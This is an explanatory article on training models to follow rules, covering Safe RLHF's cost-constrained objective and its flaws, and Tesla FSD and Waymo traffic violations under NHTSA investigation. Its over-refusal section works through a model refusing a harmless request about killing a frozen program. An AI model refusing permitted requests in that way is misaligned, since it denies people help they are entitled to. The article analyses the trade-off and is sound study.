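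The method has an advantage over filtering human examples when good ones are rare, because it can use the rules to generate examples of correct conduct that nobody demonstrated. But it does not strictly limit violations. The rules affect the model only through examples and grades, so the model can still recall a rule incorrectly or misapply it, and it may also retain earlier behavior. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in such models to the base model, and uses that attribution to make answers safer while the model is in use.

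A low violation rate alone doesn't show that any of these methods works, because a model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a model fulfills 1% of those and refuses 2% of the rest. It gives one harmful answer and refuses 198 harmless requests. A stricter version that prevented the one harmful answer but doubled over-refusal would refuse another 198 harmless requests.

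### Limiting the average harm

*Safe RLHF* (2023) expresses the trade-off between helpfulness and harm as an explicit constraint. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to predict which one they prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, people supply judgments instead of demonstrations, comparing answers separately for helpfulness and harm. These comparisons yield two learned scores, a reward $r$ and a violation cost $c$.

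*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the violation cost is learned. Besides the comparisons, each answer has a label $s$, which is 1 if the answer is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. For a more harmful answer $y_1$ and a less harmful answer $y_2$ to the same request, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_1)-c(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1c(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2c(y_2)\big)$$

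where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The first term makes the more harmful answer score higher. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

The language model then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the limit, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ controls how close the new model stays to it. Training uses the Lagrangian method, with a multiplier $\lambda$ on the violation cost.

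As with other limits on averages, some answers can be much worse than the limit, and here the negative scores of safe answers can offset the positive scores of harmful ones. If 90 answers score −1 and ten harmful ones score 5, the average is −0.4, so the model meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of its answers are harmful.

The method can also cause over-refusal, because the same multiplier $\lambda$ applies to every request. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and the cost model misclassifies this as harmful. A full answer has a reward of 3 and a violation cost of 1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a violation cost of −1. The answer scores higher when $3-\lambda>\lambda$, or $\lambda<1.5$. If truly harmful requests push $\lambda$ above 1.5, the model will refuse this harmless one too.

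*BeaverTails* (2023) reports an early test on Alpaca-7B. After training, the model's answers to prompts designed to provoke harm had lower violation costs. But a learned cost model produced these scores, so the test would miss any kind of harm that the cost model doesn't detect.

Later methods change parts of this design. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several others. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the limit with high confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of violation costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. The paper's method, LARA, applies the trade-off between reward and violation cost as the model generates text. It doesn't change the trained model, so, like a shield, it would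 leave any inherited habits in place.

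## The record of driving systems on public roads

Tesla's trouble with stop signs, the best-known real case of a company training cars on drivers who mostly break a rule, began with a violation that the company had programmed. In February 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because their Full Self-Driving (FSD) software could let them roll through stop signs. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to supervise it. The recalled feature let a car pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla's engineers had written these conditions, so they could fix the behavior with an update that turned the feature off.

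### Training a car to stop

In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of FSD. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, and Musk said that version 12 had almost none. Version 12's network learned from videos recorded by Tesla cars. No line of code made it stop at stop signs, so if the car rolled through one, Tesla could not correct this by switching off a feature.

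Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, said during the drive that only 0.5% of people in the company's data stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. At one intersection, the car still slowed without stopping and drove over the line.

The 0.5% figure is far below the 38% and 24% found in the two counts of full stops described earlier. A stricter definition of a full stop could explain much of the gap. A car's sensors can register a speed of 1 km/h, which a person watching a video might take for a stop.

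Since the code contained no stop-sign rule, the special training presumably relied on recordings of drivers who did stop. Tesla would then have used filtering if it discarded the rolled stops, or reweighting if it only gave them less weight. Musk's remarks, as Kothari reports them, fit either method and contain no sign of conditioning or an explicit constraint.

A large fleet makes both methods more practical. Even if only 0.5% of approaches are full stops, a million cars that each pass ten stop signs a day would provide 50,000 full stops daily. The cars also record their own speed, so a program can tell quite accurately whether a car stopped. It must also check where the car stopped, because some drivers halt behind another car in a queue and then roll across the line. If the program counted these as full stops, they could easily outnumber the real ones, as with the imperfect detector described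 earlier.

Since so few drivers make a full stop, many of those who do may be waiting for cross traffic rather than obeying the sign. A network trained on them could learn to stop for traffic instead of the sign, and would then still roll through empty crossings. To prevent this, Tesla would need examples of full stops at empty crossings, and those examples are presumably even rarer.

Later incidents are hard to use as evidence of how well the training worked. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, that killed an 82-year-old. Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on, but the system could have been either FSD or the simpler Autopilot. Basic Autopilot mainly keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed, so a car using it might run a stop sign because the software has no function for stopping there.

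The same problem arises with a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, for which a Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible in 2025. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a car that ran a stop sign, but PBS notes that the crash involved Autopilot, not FSD. The crash also happened years before FSD version 12.

Owner complaints are not much help either, because drivers who habitually roll through stop signs are unlikely to report their car for doing the same.

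### Red lights and wrong-way driving

Drivers do complain when a car runs a red light. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document, puts the number of cars with FSD at 2,882,566. It lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. The reports fall into three main groups, with some reports in more than one:

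| Alleged violation | Drivers' complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or failing to stop properly at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering oncoming lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

FSD may have learned some of its red-light violations from human drivers, who also run red lights, but several details point to other causes. Some drivers said the car had failed to detect the light or display its color correctly, which suggests misperception. Several incidents also happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland. A habit copied from human drivers would probably show up at similar intersections elsewhere, whereas an unusual signal layout or a map error could affect just one. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem at the Joppa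 intersection.

In at least some of the crashes, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive on while the light was still red. According to Sina, investigators concluded from this that the system had probably seen the light and made a bad decision. NHTSA's document does not include this conclusion. The car could instead have misread the red light as green after stopping, perhaps because the light for the next lane had changed. It could also have learned from people to set off when neighboring cars do, or to continue after stopping, as US drivers are usually allowed to do when turning right on red. In these last two cases, the car would have learned to run a red light from drivers who broke no rule.

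NHTSA's totals also combine versions of FSD that Tesla labeled "Beta" with later ones labeled "Supervised". Some of the violations could therefore come from the hand-written code that Tesla used before version 12.

By December 2025, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it extended the investigation explicitly to violations at railroad crossings and sent Tesla eleven requests. It wanted the miles driven each month with FSD on, the details of every relevant complaint and crash, Tesla's tests and software changes, and the company's own assessment of the causes. For each crash, it also requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with

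- how the system classified signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it was right
- whether this conflicted with the map
- what the system planned to do
- what it displayed to the driver, and any warnings
- what the driver did.

These timelines could show whether the system misperceived something or made a bad decision. But if it recognized a red light and planned to cross it anyway, the timelines would not show why. NHTSA did not specifically ask how Tesla trained FSD or how often the drivers in the training data ran red lights, although Tesla could discuss these topics in its assessment of the causes.

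Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to answer its information request. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) states that in January the company still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla had found these records by keyword and said that many were unrelated, so the figure is not a count of violations. For the detailed questions about individual incidents, Tesla expected to process ten a week. In March, NHTSA gave it until April 13 to describe its tests and software changes.

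Sina reported in early September 2026 that the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an investigation, and had not led to a recall. NHTSA can close such a case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis. In March 2026 it upgraded a separate investigation, which covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and examines whether FSD can detect and respond to reduced visibility. That investigation concerns perception rather than rule violations learned from human drivers.

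### Speeding in school zones

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Robotaxi videos show speeding, driving into wrong lane* (2025) describes a video from the first day in which a car reached 35 mph shortly after passing a 30 mph sign. Many people drive 5 mph over the limit, and the car may have copied them. Alternatively, it may have missed the sign, or Tesla may have set it to allow a margin above the limit.

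In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them from social media videos, and no crashes. The agency estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 cars, and opened a file on October 9 to decide whether to investigate. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) gives the deadline for that decision as around January 21, 2027.

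Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). Tesla did answer NHTSA's 2025 questions about the safety of the robotaxi service, but told the agency that its answers were confidential business information.

A school zone is harder for a car than an ordinary speed limit because the lower limit applies only at certain times, so the car has to detect both where the zone is and whether it is active. Streetsblog USA (2025) reports that a city working group had given Tesla maps of schools and school zones, which would help with location but not necessarily with timing. Reading the signs may also be a problem. In September 2026, Claims Journal reported that a Belgian safety group had found Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits.

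A few videos can't show which of these explanations is right, but observers could narrow them down by comparing the speeds of robotaxis and human drivers in the same zone, both when it is active and when it is not. If the human drivers slow down when the zone becomes active but the robotaxis don't, the robotaxis probably aren't recognizing the lower limit. If both slow down by about the same amount but still exceed the limit, it is more likely that the robotaxis inherited the speeding from human drivers.

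### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator, combines learned networks with explicit rules and safety checks. In late 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that failed to slow or stop fully for school buses, even though stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights is a clear rule that such a system might be expected to follow reliably. Claims Journal reports that the National Transportation Safety Board began a similar investigation several months later.

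Waymo responded with several software updates and a recall. According to Electrek's *Waymo founder trashes Tesla safety as Waymos illegally pass school buses*, the Austin school district said that the violations continued, including one two days after the recall. The updates may still have reduced the number of violations. If the cars met 1,000 stopped buses a month and illegally passed 20 of them before an update and 4 afterwards, the update would have prevented 80% of the violations, but the district would still see about one a week.

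A software rule for stopped school buses can fail if the car doesn't recognize the flashing lights or the bus's extended stop sign. It can also fail if engineers defined the situation too narrowly, for example by overlooking cars that are already beside the bus when the lights start flashing. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and a learned planner could copy them wherever the rule fails to apply.

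Tesla's cars have made the same mistake in staged tests. Streetsblog USA describes activists' demonstrations in which a Tesla drove past a school bus's warning signs and hit a dummy. One tester said they had tried it many times and it was not a rare case. The testers were critics of the company, so it would be valuable for someone independent to repeat the tests. Still, staged tests, unlike incident reports, let testers change one thing at a time, for instance by switching off the bus's lights or removing the dummy, to find out what the car reacts to.

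### From incidents to rates and causes

To calculate how often a system breaks a rule, researchers need to know how many opportunities it had to do so. A system with 60 recorded violations at a million red lights is safer in this respect than one with 20 at 100,000.

Mileage is a poor substitute for a count of the red lights that the cars encountered. Sina cites Tesla's figure of more than 10 billion miles driven with FSD worldwide by May 2026. Dividing that by the 80 reports that NHTSA listed in December 2025 gives about 125 million miles per report. But the two figures cover different places and periods, and most violations probably never lead to a report. Many of the miles were on highways, where there are no traffic lights. NHTSA's request for monthly mileage would give it better mileage figures, but not the number of red lights.

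Even the size of a fleet can be uncertain. Lambert notes that Tesla doesn't disclose how many robotaxis it operates, and that volunteers tracking them had counted only a few dozen active cars in June 2026. Tesla has since added the new Cybercab, but NHTSA's estimate of 1,000 may include registered cars that are not in service. The number of incidents per active car could therefore be much higher than a rate based on the official figures.

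Human supervision also hides violations. During the 2023 demonstration, Musk had to intervene when the car nearly ran a red light. Fortune (2025) quotes a robotaxi passenger whose car tried to cross railroad tracks as a train approached, until the safety observer stopped it. The passenger said the car "did not see" the train, but couldn't have known what the software detected. Researchers measuring how well a policy follows rules should count these attempts as violations, as NHTSA does in its request to Tesla, so that they don't credit the software for the supervisor's interventions.

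To find the cause of a violation, researchers would also need to know what the system perceived and how the company trained it, but companies seldom publish either. In the investigation of poor visibility, one of Tesla's responses has no public version because the company requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises a similar concern about redactions in federal crash records.

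Outsiders could still learn a good deal by filming a few stop signs in a city with robotaxis, counting every approach, and comparing the robotaxis with human drivers. Robotaxis suit this better than privately owned Teslas, because a roadside observer can't tell whether a private car has FSD switched on. If the robotaxis always stopped where most people roll through, we would know that they had not kept the human habit, whichever remedy the company used. If they rolled through too, they might have inherited the habit, or engineers might have programmed it, as they did in the feature Tesla recalled.
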